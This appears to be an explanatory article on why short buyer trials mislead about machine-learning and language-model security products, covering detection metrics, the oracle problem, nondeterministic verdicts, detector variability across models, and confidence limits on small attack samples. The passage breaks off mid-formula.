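# Why Ordinary Software Testing Misses the Failures of Machine-Learning Security Products, and What to Measure Instead

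## What does a security product trial assume, and which products break the assumptions?

A security product is software that looks for attacks on an organisation's computers and either blocks them or warns a person. Antivirus programs examine files, intrusion detection systems examine network traffic, and email filters separate fraud and spam from ordinary mail. Before paying for one, a careful buyer installs it for a few days or weeks, runs some attacks against it and counts how many it catches. The industry calls this a proof of concept, or a trial.

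Buyers got into the habit of running trials with products built from written rules, such as "raise an alarm if a file contains this string of bytes". Many current products instead use a statistical model trained on large collections of examples, or connect a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to a company's logs and let it investigate. Several vendors, analysts and consultants now argue that the usual trial gives misleading results for these products. How far they are right depends on what a trial assumes.

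### From installation to score

The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the procedure. NIST never finished a revision it drafted in 2012 and has since retired the draft. The 2007 guide advises buyers to first narrow their options using manuals, reviews and the experience of people they trust at other organizations, then test only the few products that remain.

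Evaluators test security products on the buyer's own network and in a laboratory. On the buyer's network, a device called a load balancer sends each candidate an identical copy of the traffic, and the evaluator compares the alarms. Traffic passes through the device in only one direction, so a faulty product cannot disrupt the business. In the laboratory, the evaluator sets up attacking and victim machines and launches attacks with existing tools and custom scripts. The evaluator also tests whether products can block attacks there, since a wrong block on the live network would interrupt legitimate work. Before comparing the candidates, the evaluator tries to tune them alike. For example, if one raises an alarm after five failed logins, the others should too.

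Scarfone and Mell considered such thorough in-house testing generally infeasible, and they knew of no standard method or standard set of attacks for it. They still thought a limited test worthwhile, because it usually improves on a paper evaluation. Mell, Hu and colleagues (2003) had complained in *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that purchasing managers relied too often on vendors' claims and on trade-magazine reviews of limited scope.

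*Crying wolf* (Newman, Snyder and Thayer, 2002), a magazine review, tested seven commercial intrusion detection products and one open-source product on a live stretch of an internet provider's network for a month. The reviewers were not impressed because, according to the article's subtitle, false alarms hid the attacks. A product can detect an intrusion and still be useless if the warning sits among thousands of worthless ones, so a trial has to count both missed attacks and false alarms.

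### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a trial consists of 1,000 cases, where each case is one input to the product, such as a file or an alert. The evaluator knows that 100 are attacks and 900 are harmless. The product gives a verdict on each.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (100 cases) | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Harmless (900 cases) | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives |

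Recall is the share of real attacks that the product catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the product flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 90 out of 135, or about 67%, so an analyst who follows up every alarm wastes about a third of the effort. Precision falls when the base rate, the share of all cases that are attacks, is lower than the 10% in this trial.

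Vendors often combine precision and recall into a single figure called F1, their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The product in the table has an F1 of 0.77. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a product can't get a high F1 here by flagging everything. If it flagged all 1,000 cases, its recall would be 100% and its precision 10%. The ordinary average would be 55%, but F1 would be 0.18. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is easier to inflate. The product in the table scores 94.5%, and a product that never raised an alarm would score 90%.

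F1 gives a missed attack the same weight as a false alarm, which makes it a poor fit for security work, where an unnoticed theft of customer records does more harm than ten wasted minutes. Most detection products have a sensitivity setting that trades one error for the other. The graph of detection rate against false-alarm rate across all the settings is called a receiver operating characteristic curve. Mell and colleagues pointed out that the best setting depends on the loss from a false alarm, the value of a detection and how common attacks are. They also warned evaluators to measure both rates at the same setting, because otherwise a vendor can report the detection rate with the sensitivity turned up and the false-alarm rate with it turned down.

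Even the false-positive rate depends on what counts as one harmless case. For an antivirus program, it is a file. For network traffic, it could be a packet, a connection or an hour, and the same 45 false alarms give a rate of 0.00045% over ten million harmless packets but 5% over 900 harmless connections. Mell and colleagues preferred to report false alarms per unit of time.

### What the trial borrows from software testing

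A trial's result is statistical, but buyers tend to read it the way a programmer reads the result of a software test. In an ordinary test, a specification defines what the program should do, the tester supplies an input, and a script compares the output with the expected one. The security consultancy NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit* gives the example of a discount function that must return 10 for an order of 100. If the test passes today and fails tomorrow, developers infer that someone has changed the code, and they rely heavily on that inference. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) describes how Google runs tests before and after a code change goes in, and uses the results to decide whether the change is acceptable and whether the project is ready for release.

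The comparison works only if somebody knows the right answer. A test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978, is a procedure that tells right behaviour from wrong, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, for which nobody can say what the output ought to be, such as a simulation that computes an unknown number. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines ground truth as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and adds that nobody has access to it outside trivial cases. Real oracles may accept some wrong behaviour, which makes them unsound, or reject some right behaviour, which makes them incomplete. When no automatic oracle is adequate, a person has to judge.

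In a security trial, the oracle is the evaluator's list of which cases were attacks. This list can be wrong even though the evaluator launched the attacks. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* describes attack programs that stop by themselves when the victim machine lacks the weakness they exploit, and products that raise an alarm only when an attack could succeed. An evaluator who overlooks this will record a missed attack where no attack took place. The problem is worse in the live half of a trial, because real traffic contains malicious activity that nobody planted, and it is sometimes unclear whether an alarm was justified.

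Comparing vendors side by side helps only partly. It amounts to what Weyuker called a pseudo-oracle, where the evaluator feeds the same input to several systems that should behave alike and treats any disagreement as a sign of error. If two products disagree about a file, at least one is wrong, but if all of them pass it as harmless, the evaluator learns very little because they may all have missed the same threat.

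Mistakes in the answer list also tend to stay hidden. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of a standard test set for language-model agents, observes that an oracle, the part of a test that decides whether an answer is correct, "is exercised by every test run and tested by none". The study adapts mutation testing, in which a tester plants a deliberate fault in a program to see whether the tests catch it, by planting faults in the oracle instead. A buyer could do something similar with little effort by deliberately mislabelling a few cases and seeing whether anyone on the evaluation team objects.

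### Four assumptions

A trial that runs each case once and ranks vendors by their totals assumes that the same input always gets the same verdict, that the tested cases represent later ones, that the evaluator knows the correct answer, and that a correct verdict means the product's method is sound.

None of these assumptions was ever quite safe, even for products that follow written rules. When researchers at the University of California at Davis tested an early intrusion detector that searched traffic for keywords, it missed some of their attacks. Adding keywords improved its score on those attacks, but that is weak evidence of how it would do on the next one. Mell and colleagues also describe signatures (the patterns such products search for) that raised an alarm whenever the word "help" appeared near the start of certain connections. A product can get full marks for catching a staged attack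 with a signature like that, even though the match is a poor reason to raise an alarm.

A sloppy trial of a rule-based product leaves gaps, but a competent evaluator can fill them by reading the rules. Anyone who can open the rule that looks for "help" can guess what harmless traffic will set it off and fix the rule. The rule will also do the same thing tomorrow. Two newer families of product remove this option in different ways.

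### Learned classifiers and language-model agents

A learned classifier sorts cases into classes with a formula whose numbers, called weights, come from training. The standard example is detecting malware, or malicious software. The vendor collects files that analysts have labelled malicious or harmless and turns each file into a list of measurements, such as its size, the system functions it calls and the statistics of its bytes. A training program adjusts the weights until malicious files get high scores and harmless ones low scores. In use, the product measures and scores each new file and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Network detection works in much the same way, with connections instead of files.

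While a model's weights stay frozen, the same file gets the same score and therefore the same verdict. NVISO, which stresses the variability of AI systems, grants that classical machine learning can be deterministic in this sense. But nobody can read the weights and tell which harmless files will land on the wrong side of the threshold. Email filtering supplied two examples in the spring of 2025, neither caused by a rule that an engineer had written against the sender. For two days ending on 24 April, a machine-learning model in Microsoft's Exchange Online email service marked legitimate messages from Adobe as spam because they resembled spam, as TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reported. On 25 April, Exchange Online began quarantining messages from Gmail accounts. According to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025), Microsoft again traced the fault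 to a machine-learning model and fixed it at the start of May.

The second family consists of agents, which are language models that choose and carry out several steps before they answer. They are often used to triage alerts in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's alerts and responds to attacks. If an alert reports that an employee's account has logged in from an unfamiliar country, an agent might search the account's login history, look up the foreign address in a database of known attackers, check whether the account downloaded anything afterwards, and then dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst. Another agent might check the downloads first, because the order and number of steps are not fixed in advance. Code-scanning agents work similarly, reading a program's source code to find weaknesses.

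Language models write their output piece by piece, usually choosing each piece by a weighted random draw among likely candidates. A different draw early on can lead an agent to run a different log search, find different evidence, and sometimes reach a different verdict on an identical alert. Researchers have measured these changes in verdict. An agent also has the same problem as the classifier, since its weights are no easier to read.

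The literature often conflates randomness with unpredictability. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) attributes "unpredictable" behaviour to nondeterminism, meaning that a system can give different outputs for the same input under the same settings. It also notes that systems change as they learn, which is a separate issue. A fair die is random, but anyone can predict that about a sixth of many throws will be fours. A frozen malware classifier involves no chance, yet its next mistake may still surprise its designers. The two properties therefore need different tests in a trial. Running the same alert through an agent twenty times shows how much its verdicts vary by chance. A frozen classifier will give the same verdict on the same file every time, so the evaluator has to find new files.

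### Who says that trials fall short

SimSpace, which sells cyber ranges (replicas of a computer network in which people can stage attacks safely), makes the claim most directly. In an undated guide for buyers, *Evaluating Security Vendor AI Performance*, the company says proof-of-concept tests "fall short" because they cannot account for the "statistical unpredictability" of models or the complex reasoning chains of agents. The guide compares four kinds of testing and rates "live-fire" simulation highest for fidelity, with SimSpace's own product, AI Proving Grounds, as the only example in the top tier. This commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but SimSpace gives no measurements to support it. It doesn't count the trials that led buyers to a bad product or compare the verdicts of ordinary trials with those reached in a range.

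Haris Pylarinos, who also has something to sell as the founder and head of the hacking-exercise company Hack The Box, makes a similar case in Computer Weekly's *Confidence in AI-powered cyber must be earned, not assumed*. He points out that attackers will look for the inputs on which a product fails, which a demonstration is not designed to find. He also argues that familiar methods of validation are not enough because a model's outputs vary with context, input structure and interaction history. This second argument is weaker, because any program's output varies with its input.

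*Gold Rush Or Fool's Gold*, from the analyst firm Forrester, comes closer to the oracle problem. An agent's verdict on an alert may be right or wrong, but its written account of the investigation has no single correct form. The report lists how vendors evaluate the output. Some compare it with a reference set of good answers, and some have people check a sample. Others ask a second language model to judge it, a method Forrester calls inherently unreliable. Some only count customers' thumbs-up clicks. A buyer told that a triage agent is "95% accurate" should ask which method produced the number.

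Security products have had statistical tests for decades, so critics tend to overstate how tidy earlier testing was. In 1999 the Lincoln Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested more than 18 research intrusion detectors on simulated traffic like that of an Air Force base, with more than 200 instances of 58 attack types hidden in it. The laboratory reported detection rates and false-alarm rates, as Mell and colleagues later recommended. Antivirus testing still works this way. For its *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), AV-Comparatives ran 20 products against live threats and lowered the awards of those with many false alarms. Attacks on the product itself are not new either. SimSpace warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process, but in 2003 Mell and colleagues were already asking how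 a detector would cope with an attacker who flooded its operator with decoy alarms.

Ordinary software does not always give the same test results either. A flaky test passes in some runs and fails in others. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) cites a study of open-source projects in which flaky tests accounted for 13% of failed builds. In the academic studies that *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) collects, only 0.5% to 1% of tests were flaky, but Google found some flakiness in almost 16% of its own. Flaky tests were involved in 84% of the changes from pass to fail at Google, so engineers there had good reason to suspect the test before the code when a passing test began to fail.

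Many software teams rerun a flaky test several times and accept the code if a single run passes. That is reasonable when the program is steady and the variation comes from the test or its surroundings, such as a slow network connection. A triage agent needs a different remedy because the variation is in the product. Under the same rule, it could pass a test on an attack that it dismisses two times out of three.

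## Why can a product give different verdicts on the same input?

Two customers of a security-scanning service independently noticed that rescanning unchanged code gave a different number of findings, even though the model behind the service had not changed. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), who run a scanning platform themselves, attribute the difference to the normal randomness in how a language model generates its output.

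A verdict flip is a change of verdict on the same case between two runs. Chance can cause one, but so can rounding inside the computer, an agent's early steps or stored memory, or a supplier's change to the underlying model.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model's output is made of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token is chosen by a random draw called sampling. The model computes a score for every token it knows, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities for the draw. The software divides each score by a setting called temperature, then makes each token's probability proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the result. A lower temperature makes the draw favour the highest-scoring token more strongly.

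Suppose an agent has finished investigating an alert and its next word can only be "dismiss", with a score of 2, or "escalate", with a score of 1. At temperature 1 the agent dismisses the alert 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and at 0.2 more than 99%. At temperature zero the software takes the word with the highest score instead of sampling.

Lowering the temperature to make verdicts more consistent can make the product worse. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each coding agent ten times on 500 tasks repairing faults in real software. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. Another, Devstral-2, did about equally well at its usual low temperature and at zero. The study didn't test security products, but a buyer who insists on temperature zero should check that recall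 hasn't dropped.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

In the same experiment, scores varied between runs even at temperature zero. The model Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks in each of ten runs at that setting. Lowering the temperature to zero never reduced the spread between runs, and in some configurations the spread grew.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains the remaining variation. Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits. A machine that keeps only three digits adds 1,230 and 23.4 and gets 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The lab summed the same eight numbers in shuffled orders and got 102 different answers.

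The lab argues that verdicts vary mainly because the number of requests a server handles together varies. To save time, a server groups requests from different customers into a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so an alert could get one verdict at noon and another at three in the morning. Many engineers instead blame the graphics chips that run the models, since these do thousands of additions at once and might finish them in a random order. The lab argues that this is mostly wrong, because it repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same bits each time.

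Rounding errors are tiny and usually don't change the output. But when two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding error can change which one scores higher, and the text then continues from a different token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the same effect when engineers change the number or version of the chips. It found the effect especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

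Engineers can fix this by making the software add in the same order whatever the batch size, but this slows it down. Thinking Machines Lab's version ran 61.5% slower than normal, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. That later version also accepts a fixed seed (a starting number for the random draws) with each request, so outputs can repeat exactly even when sampling above temperature zero. A vendor that runs its own models could offer this to a customer, but one that rents a model from another company can't turn it on itself.

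Repeatable runs are possible in practice. In *LEAP* (2026), a study of ways to speed up agents, two runs of the main model with the same configuration made identical decisions on every task. Some decisions changed when a second model proposed actions in advance, which introduced small numerical differences. On planning tasks, where the main model needed only a second or two per step, 83% to 96% of the runs still matched the original. On most tasks where it reasoned for 10 to 12 seconds per step, at least one decision changed.

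### How an early difference spreads

Before each step, an agent's model receives its instructions, everything it has written so far and everything its tools have returned, so a different word in the first step changes the input to the second. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of the text, then took quite different approaches to the task.

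Noumi and colleagues set an upper limit on how often two runs can follow the same path. Suppose an agent makes L decisions that chance can affect, and at each one the probability that two runs choose alike is at most k. The runs match completely only if they agree at all L decisions, so the probability of a complete match is at most k to the power L. The decisions don't have to be independent, provided the chance of agreement at each one is at most k when the runs have matched so far.

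A triage agent might make 20 decisions about an alert, each time making its usual choice with 95% probability and one unusual choice with 5% probability. Two runs agree on a decision if both make the usual choice or both make the unusual one, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. The probability that they agree on all 20 decisions is 0.905²⁰, about 14%. With 100 decisions, it falls to about one in 22,000.

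Noumi and colleagues conclude from the formula that removing decisions helps far more than lowering the temperature, but this doesn't follow from the formula alone. In the example, cutting the number of decisions from 20 to 10 raises the chance of a complete match to about 37%, and so does cutting the rate of unusual choices from 5% to 2.5%. Their advice also depends on a practical judgement that lowering the temperature changes k only a little, while a designer can often take many decisions away from the model, for example by using ordinary code to sort the files before the model sees them and by capping the number of steps.

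A buyer doesn't need two runs to match completely, though. They can search the logs in a different order and both escalate the alert, so we can infer little about agreement between verdicts from a bound on agreement between paths. Han (2026) also warns in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* that an identical outcome doesn't show that the agent reached it in the same way.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) measures how much the earlier steps determine the outcome in simulated medical consultations where a model plays the doctor. The researchers kept the record of each consultation, removed the final diagnosis and had the model produce it again ten times. For the three main models, 40% to 61% of the records led to the same result every time. Another 17% to 34% were ambiguous, meaning the same record led to both right and wrong diagnoses. The researchers had picked scenarios where the models were sometimes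 right and sometimes wrong, so ambiguous records are probably less common in ordinary cases. Still, a security agent could collect the same evidence twice and reach opposite verdicts.

### Memory and changes at the supplier

Some agents keep notes from one case to the next. An analyst might tell a triage agent on Wednesday that a certain server always logs in at night, and the agent will then treat Friday's alert differently from an identical one on Monday. That may be an improvement, but it makes repeated tests hard to interpret. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) uses agreement between runs as a sign of how certain an agent is, with a calculation that assumes the runs are independent. If an evaluator sends the same alert to an agent ten times and the agent saves its conclusions, the runs are not independent, and the last nine may agree with the first only because the agent has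 read its earlier notes. The evaluator should clear the memory, or restore a saved copy of it, before every run.

For the same reason, two vendors whose agents learn during a trial should get the cases in the same order.

Many vendors also rent the language model inside their product from a provider, which may update it on its own schedule. In Han's credit-scoring experiment, a routine update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal, and the updated model's explanation did not account for it. A security team would face the same problem if it had to explain, six months after a break-in, why its triage agent had dismissed the first alert.

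A provider can change a product's behaviour without changing the model itself. Noumi and colleagues built a platform with a component that writes hostile prompts for authorised tests, and one week that component began to refuse work it had done the week before. Nobody had changed the platform's code, but the provider had changed the safety filter around its model. Noumi and colleagues recommend that vendors request a dated version of a model rather than "the latest", and that they run a fixed set of test cases at the start of each campaign to catch such changes. Han cautions that other things on the provider's side can still change even when the version number is fixed.

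### What a different model does to a detector

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, November 2026) shows the size of the effect in software that checks agent skills. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that teaches an AI agent a task, such as summarising a spreadsheet. Anyone can publish one on public sites called skill hubs. In a campaign uncovered in February 2026, attackers used a hub to distribute hundreds of malicious skills, and hubs now scan what people upload. The researchers tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. Four of the detectors can use a language model, and the researchers tested each of these with three different models.

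The largest change came from AI-Infra-Guard, a detector made by the Chinese company Tencent, on MalWild, a dataset of 95 malicious and 34 harmless skills from public hubs. The detector caught about 69 of the malicious skills with the model Qwen3.6 (F1 0.79) but nine with DeepSeek-V4 (F1 0.16). A buyer could not have seen this difference in the combined results for all seven datasets, where its F1 was 0.89 with Qwen3.6 and 0.86 with DeepSeek-V4.

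Those two MalWild scores come from single runs. When the researchers repeated the test with Qwen3.6, three runs averaged 0.73, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 0.06. Variation on that scale can't explain a drop to 0.16. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had switched off Qwen3.6's reasoning in this detector. With reasoning on, a single check took more than 1,000 seconds. MalWild is also a hard test. All 34 of its harmless skills had been labeled "malicious" until the researchers reviewed them, so they look suspicious.

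No model was best for every detector. GPT-5.4 gave NVIDIA's skillspector detector its highest F1. In skill-vetter, a detector from the hub community, the same model raised recall only from about 93% to 95%, but raised the false-positive rate from about 7% to 31%. A vendor's switch to a newer model is therefore weak evidence that its product will improve.

The accuracy of log searches also depends on the language model. In *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs*, Luo, Piet and Wagner (2026) built Sieve, which has a language model write a short program to answer an analyst's plain-English question from the logs. On 133 questions, Sieve's average F1 was 0.947 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.838 with GPT-5.4, although the two models tie on a widely used general ranking. On the hardest questions about network address records, it was 0.861 with Gemini and 0.467 with GPT-5.4. Luo and colleagues wrote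 Sieve's instructions while testing with Gemini, which may have favored that model. Every GPT-5.4 program that scored zero finished without an error but returned the wrong records, so an analyst would have had no warning.

### Steady scores, changing verdicts

The vendor, at least, can see when the model changes. Yang and colleagues also measured how much results vary when nothing changes, by running each of the four detectors three times with Qwen3.6 on the same skills and with the same settings. They averaged each detector's F1 on each of the seven datasets, and the standard deviation was no more than about 0.02 for 23 of the 28 averages.

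The individual verdicts varied much more between runs. The table gives the results for the two datasets of skills collected from real hubs. "Changed" is the share of skills that did not get the same verdict in all three runs.

| Detector | F1 on MalWild | Changed | F1 on MalSkillBench-Wild | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 0.899 ± 0.010 | 16.3% | 0.974 ± 0.003 | 2.4% |
| skill-vetter | 0.888 ± 0.020 | 33.3% | 0.967 ± 0.004 | 10.2% |
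| skillspector | 0.654 ± 0.027 | 57.4% | 0.617 ± 0.016 | 42.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 0.729 ± 0.061 | 64.3% | 0.891 ± 0.011 | 31.9% |

On MalWild, skillspector and AI-Infra-Guard changed their verdict on more than half of the skills. Their F1 also moved noticeably, so a buyer who repeated the test would have had some warning. The second dataset is more troubling because AI-Infra-Guard's F1 barely moved, even though the product changed its verdict on almost a third of the skills.

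Two runs of a product on the same cases can have the same F1 but give different verdicts, because F1 on a given set of cases depends only on the number of missed attacks and false alarms. In the example trial of 1,000 cases, the product missed 10 of 100 attacks and raised 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.77. In a second run, it could miss ten other attacks and raise 45 false alarms on other harmless cases. The F1 would be the same, but 110 verdicts would have changed.

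The detectors' designs explain some of the difference between them. Cisco's skill-scanner puts the whole skill into a single prompt. It also applies fixed rules, and the language model can add to their findings but can't remove any, so a skill that the rules alone would block is blocked in every run. AI-Infra-Guard sends an agent through three stages and used about 306,000 tokens per skill, against 11,000 for skill-scanner, so there were many more points at which random variation could change the verdict.

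Length isn't the whole explanation, however, since skill-vetter used more tokens than skillspector but changed its verdict less often. In skillspector, the model makes a second pass to discard doubtful findings. Skillspector then adds up points for the remaining findings and blocks the skill if the total reaches a threshold. One finding that survives in one run but not the next may be enough to change the verdict.

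Setting the temperature to zero would not have made skill-scanner's verdicts consistent either. Yang and colleagues cite measurements in which it changed its verdict on 14% of skills over five runs at that setting.

### Ten scans of the same code

Three runs show that verdicts change, but not how the changes are distributed. The best evidence on their distribution comes from IBM. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for weaknesses in source code using a library of rules drawn from past security repairs. Ordinary code first finds every place that matches a rule and filters out the obviously harmless ones. A language-model agent then examines each remaining match and decides whether it is a real fault.

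The researchers scanned an old version of Pillow, a software library for handling images, ten times with the same model. The first stages gave identical results, so the agent received the same 8,115 candidates in the same batches in every run. Any later differences came from the agent's judgement.

Each of the ten runs reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together they reported 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. An average run contained about 55% of the 243.

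The agent gave 93.1% of the candidates the same verdict in all ten runs, but only 23% of the findings that a customer would see appeared in every run. Overall agreement is high because most candidates are plainly harmless, and the agent labels them harmless every time. A vendor could truthfully quote either number, so a buyer who hears that a scanner is "93% consistent" should ask what the 93% is a percentage of.

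The findings that appeared in all ten runs were partly predictable from a single run. When several of the agent's judgements within a run pointed to the same fault, 73% of the resulting findings appeared in all ten runs, compared with 16% of findings that rested on one judgement.

The verdicts that vary are on borderline cases, and they flip together. The agent receives candidates in small batches that share a rule and a source file. Excluding cases where the agent gave no verdict, 509 candidates flipped between "fault" and "harmless", all in 153 of the 1,345 batches. Flips within a batch had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 means they always occur together, while the correlation between batches was practically zero. When the agent judges a file differently, it changes its verdict on several candidates at once. Ten flips in one file are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to ten,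 which matters when calculating a margin of error.

Repeated scans found more, with diminishing returns. Three runs recovered on average 76% of the 243 findings, and five runs recovered 86%. But Wu and colleagues had not confirmed that the findings were real vulnerabilities. The old version of Pillow allowed a stricter test, because it contained 21 vulnerabilities that later became public. Only five of these ever reached the agent, because the scanner had no suitable rule for the others or had filtered them out. A typical run reported one of the five, and the ten runs together found four, but repetition did not help with the 16 that never reached the agent.

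Wu and colleagues also gave the same candidates to six other models, which reported between 8 and 127 findings. One run of the original model covered 78% of the findings from the much more expensive GPT-5.5, about the same as the 79% overlap between two runs of the original. Switching to GPT-5.5 therefore changed the findings about as much as running the original model again, while other models reported far fewer findings. An evaluator can't tell how much a model update matters without first knowing how much the product's findings vary between runs of the same model.

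These results come from one piece of software and mostly one model. Over ten runs on the same code, a competing scanner from OpenAI repeated its findings much less often.

### Consistent and wrong

Smaller experiments in 2026 found the same pattern elsewhere. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could find a known weakness in each of four WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for websites. Each model faced 20 tests, five prompts for each plugin, in each of three rounds. Qwen 3.5 found the weakness in exactly 35% of the tests in every round, but it had the same result all three times in only half of the 20 tests. A buyer who saw only the 35% rate would call the model perfectly stable.

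Four plugins are a small sample. Sieve's results also varied between runs, with F1 going from 0 to 1 on a few questions. Sieve's model does nothing after it writes the program, and the same program gives the same answer each time. An analyst can read it, save it and use it again. Confining the language model to one step like this limits chance variation to that step but doesn't remove it.

A product that always dismisses a certain attack will pass any test of repeatability, so consistent verdicts are not necessarily correct. In the WordPress experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, with the same result in 95% of the tests, but it also had the most tests in which it never found the weakness. All six models missed one plugin's weakness in all 90 attempts.

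### When flips matter to a buyer

For many purposes, the average detection rate is the right measure. Suppose one detector has a 90% chance of catching each of 100 attacks, and another always catches the same 90 and misses the other ten. Over a year, a company facing many such attacks would miss about the same number with either product. If it rescans everything each night, the inconsistent detector may be better, since a second scan can catch what the first one missed.

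This reverses when an attacker can easily try again. If a detector catches a malicious upload nine times out of ten, an attacker who makes seven independent attempts has a better than even chance of getting at least one through. On a public skill hub, another upload takes almost no effort. Inside a company's network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so the attacker has fewer chances.

Flips also matter when a person acts on a single verdict and nobody checks it. A triage agent that closes alerts by itself runs once on each alert, and the trial may have shown one of its good runs. A buyer can ask the vendor to run borderline alerts several times and pass any disagreement to an analyst. This takes more computing time, and it won't catch an attack that the agent dismisses every time.

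Inconsistent verdicts also make before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Developers usually repair a fault, scan again and take the missing finding as proof that the repair worked. In IBM's ten scans, 187 of the 243 findings were missing from at least one run, even though nothing had been repaired.

Comparisons between vendors have the same weakness. One IBM scanner's counts on the same code ranged from 125 to 147 findings. If two vendors' scanners reported those counts in a trial, many buyers would prefer the one with 147.

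## How much can the numbers from a short trial prove?

Suppose a buyer stages 20 attacks and the product catches all 20. Its recall in the trial is 100%, but the buyer is paying for its recall on future attacks, and 20 cases are a small sample of those.

Statisticians calculate margins of error as if the 20 attacks were drawn at random from all the attacks the product could face. Staged attacks rarely are, because evaluators tend to pick ones that are convenient to launch. A buyer should therefore treat the calculated margins as minimums.

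### Twenty attacks out of twenty

If a product catches each attack with probability r (its true recall), and one catch doesn't affect the chance of another, the chance of catching all 20 is r²⁰. A product with 95% recall gets a perfect score 36% of the time, one with 90% recall gets it 12% of the time, and one with 86% recall gets it about 5% of the time.

By convention, evaluators rule out any recall that would give the result less than a 5% chance. Solving r²⁰ = 0.05 gives r = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861, the one-sided 95% lower limit on recall. An evaluator who always calculates the limit this way will set it above the true recall in at most 5% of trials. Catching all 20 attacks therefore supports a claim of at least 86% recall, so the product could still miss about one attack in seven.

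Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has yet had a particular side effect. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derived the limit for small drug studies. If none of n patients suffers the harm, the upper limit on its true rate is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05. They argue that an early study can accept a larger chance of error because later studies will check its result. For example, up to 31% of patients on a first dose of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. Seven patients without hearing loss would be enough to conclude, at 90% confidence (α = 0.10), that an added treatment keeps the rate below 31%. A buyer could likewise use a few attacks to weed out the worst products before paying for a longer trial of the rest.

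If something has not happened in n attempts, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) offered this shortcut, the "rule of three", to surgeons who had reported series of operations without a complication. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is close to 1 − 3/n. The paper recommends the rule for n above 30, but even at n = 20 it gives a lower limit on recall of 85%, against the exact 86%.

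An evaluator can also run the calculation backwards to find how many attacks a claim requires.

| Recall to support, at 95% confidence | Attacks needed with no miss | Attacks needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A trial with a few dozen attacks therefore can't confirm a vendor's claim of 99% recall, even if the product catches every attack. The evaluator also has to choose the number of attacks in advance. Someone who plans 59 attacks, sees one miss and then extends the trial to 93 gives a poor product two chances to pass.

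### When some attacks get through

The calculation with r²⁰ covers only a perfect score. For other scores, many textbooks give the 95% confidence interval as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed recall and n is the number of attacks. If a product catches 18 of 20 attacks, this interval runs from 77% to 103%. If it catches all 20, the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

The problem also affects results that don't look absurd. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook interval contains the true rate. With 100 cases, it does so 95.2% of the time if the true rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 10.7%. If the true rate is 0.5%, a plausible false-positive rate, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 cases and 79.2% of the time with 592.

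For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, or a similar one based on Bayesian statistics. If a product catches x of n attacks and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

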